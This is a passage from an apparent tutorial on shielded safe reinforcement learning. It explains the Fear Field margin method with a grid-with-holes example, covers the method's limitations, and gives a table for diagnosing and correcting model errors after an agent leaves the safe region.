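When observations contradict the model, the program may not yet know where the new safe region is. *Fear Field*, by Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023), describes a temporary measure. The program compares each predicted state with the one the agent actually reaches, and forbids all states within a certain distance of a known danger. This safety margin is proportional to the prediction error. The program keeps collecting data and retraining the model, and removes the margin only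 when the model has correctly predicted a set number of recent steps.

One test of this method used a grid with holes, where each action at first moved the robot one tile and later two. Suppose the robot is on tile 4 of a row with a hole on tile 6. The old model predicts that a step forward will end on tile 5, but the robot would now land in the hole. With an extra margin of one tile, tile 5 is forbidden, so the shield blocks the step even though its prediction is still wrong. The method reduced violations by an order of magnitude compared with a shield alone.

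The method has no proof of safety. It adds the margin only after the first wrong prediction, when the robot may already have fallen into a hole. In a narrow passage, the margin may also cover every tile the robot can reach, and the shield then needs a fallback again.

### Correcting the model afterwards

Once the agent is safe, the program should identify why the agent was outside the region, because the cause determines what to correct and which other permissions may be wrong.

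| Cause | Sign | Correction | Permissions to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacked a transition | the observed outcome was impossible in the model | add the transition | those that rely on the same assumption elsewhere, such as on similar tiles |
| The environment changed | recent data conflict with older data | discard the old data for that action | those based mainly on old data |
| The program has too little data | wide intervals, but no conflict | collect more data | none |
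| The agent explored outside the shield | it had just taken a blocked action at random | change the exploration rule | none |

Surviving is weak evidence that the state was safe. If the true risk is 10%, the agent will survive nine times out of ten. The program should add the observed transitions to its counts as usual, but it should not restore a permission just because the agent survived.

For a shield that rules out violations, the program can trace the episode back to the last state inside the new safe region to find the step that went wrong. It then checks whether the new shield would have blocked the action the agent took there. If so, the update has already corrected the mistake. If not, the new model is still missing a transition, because in that model every permitted action keeps the agent inside the region.
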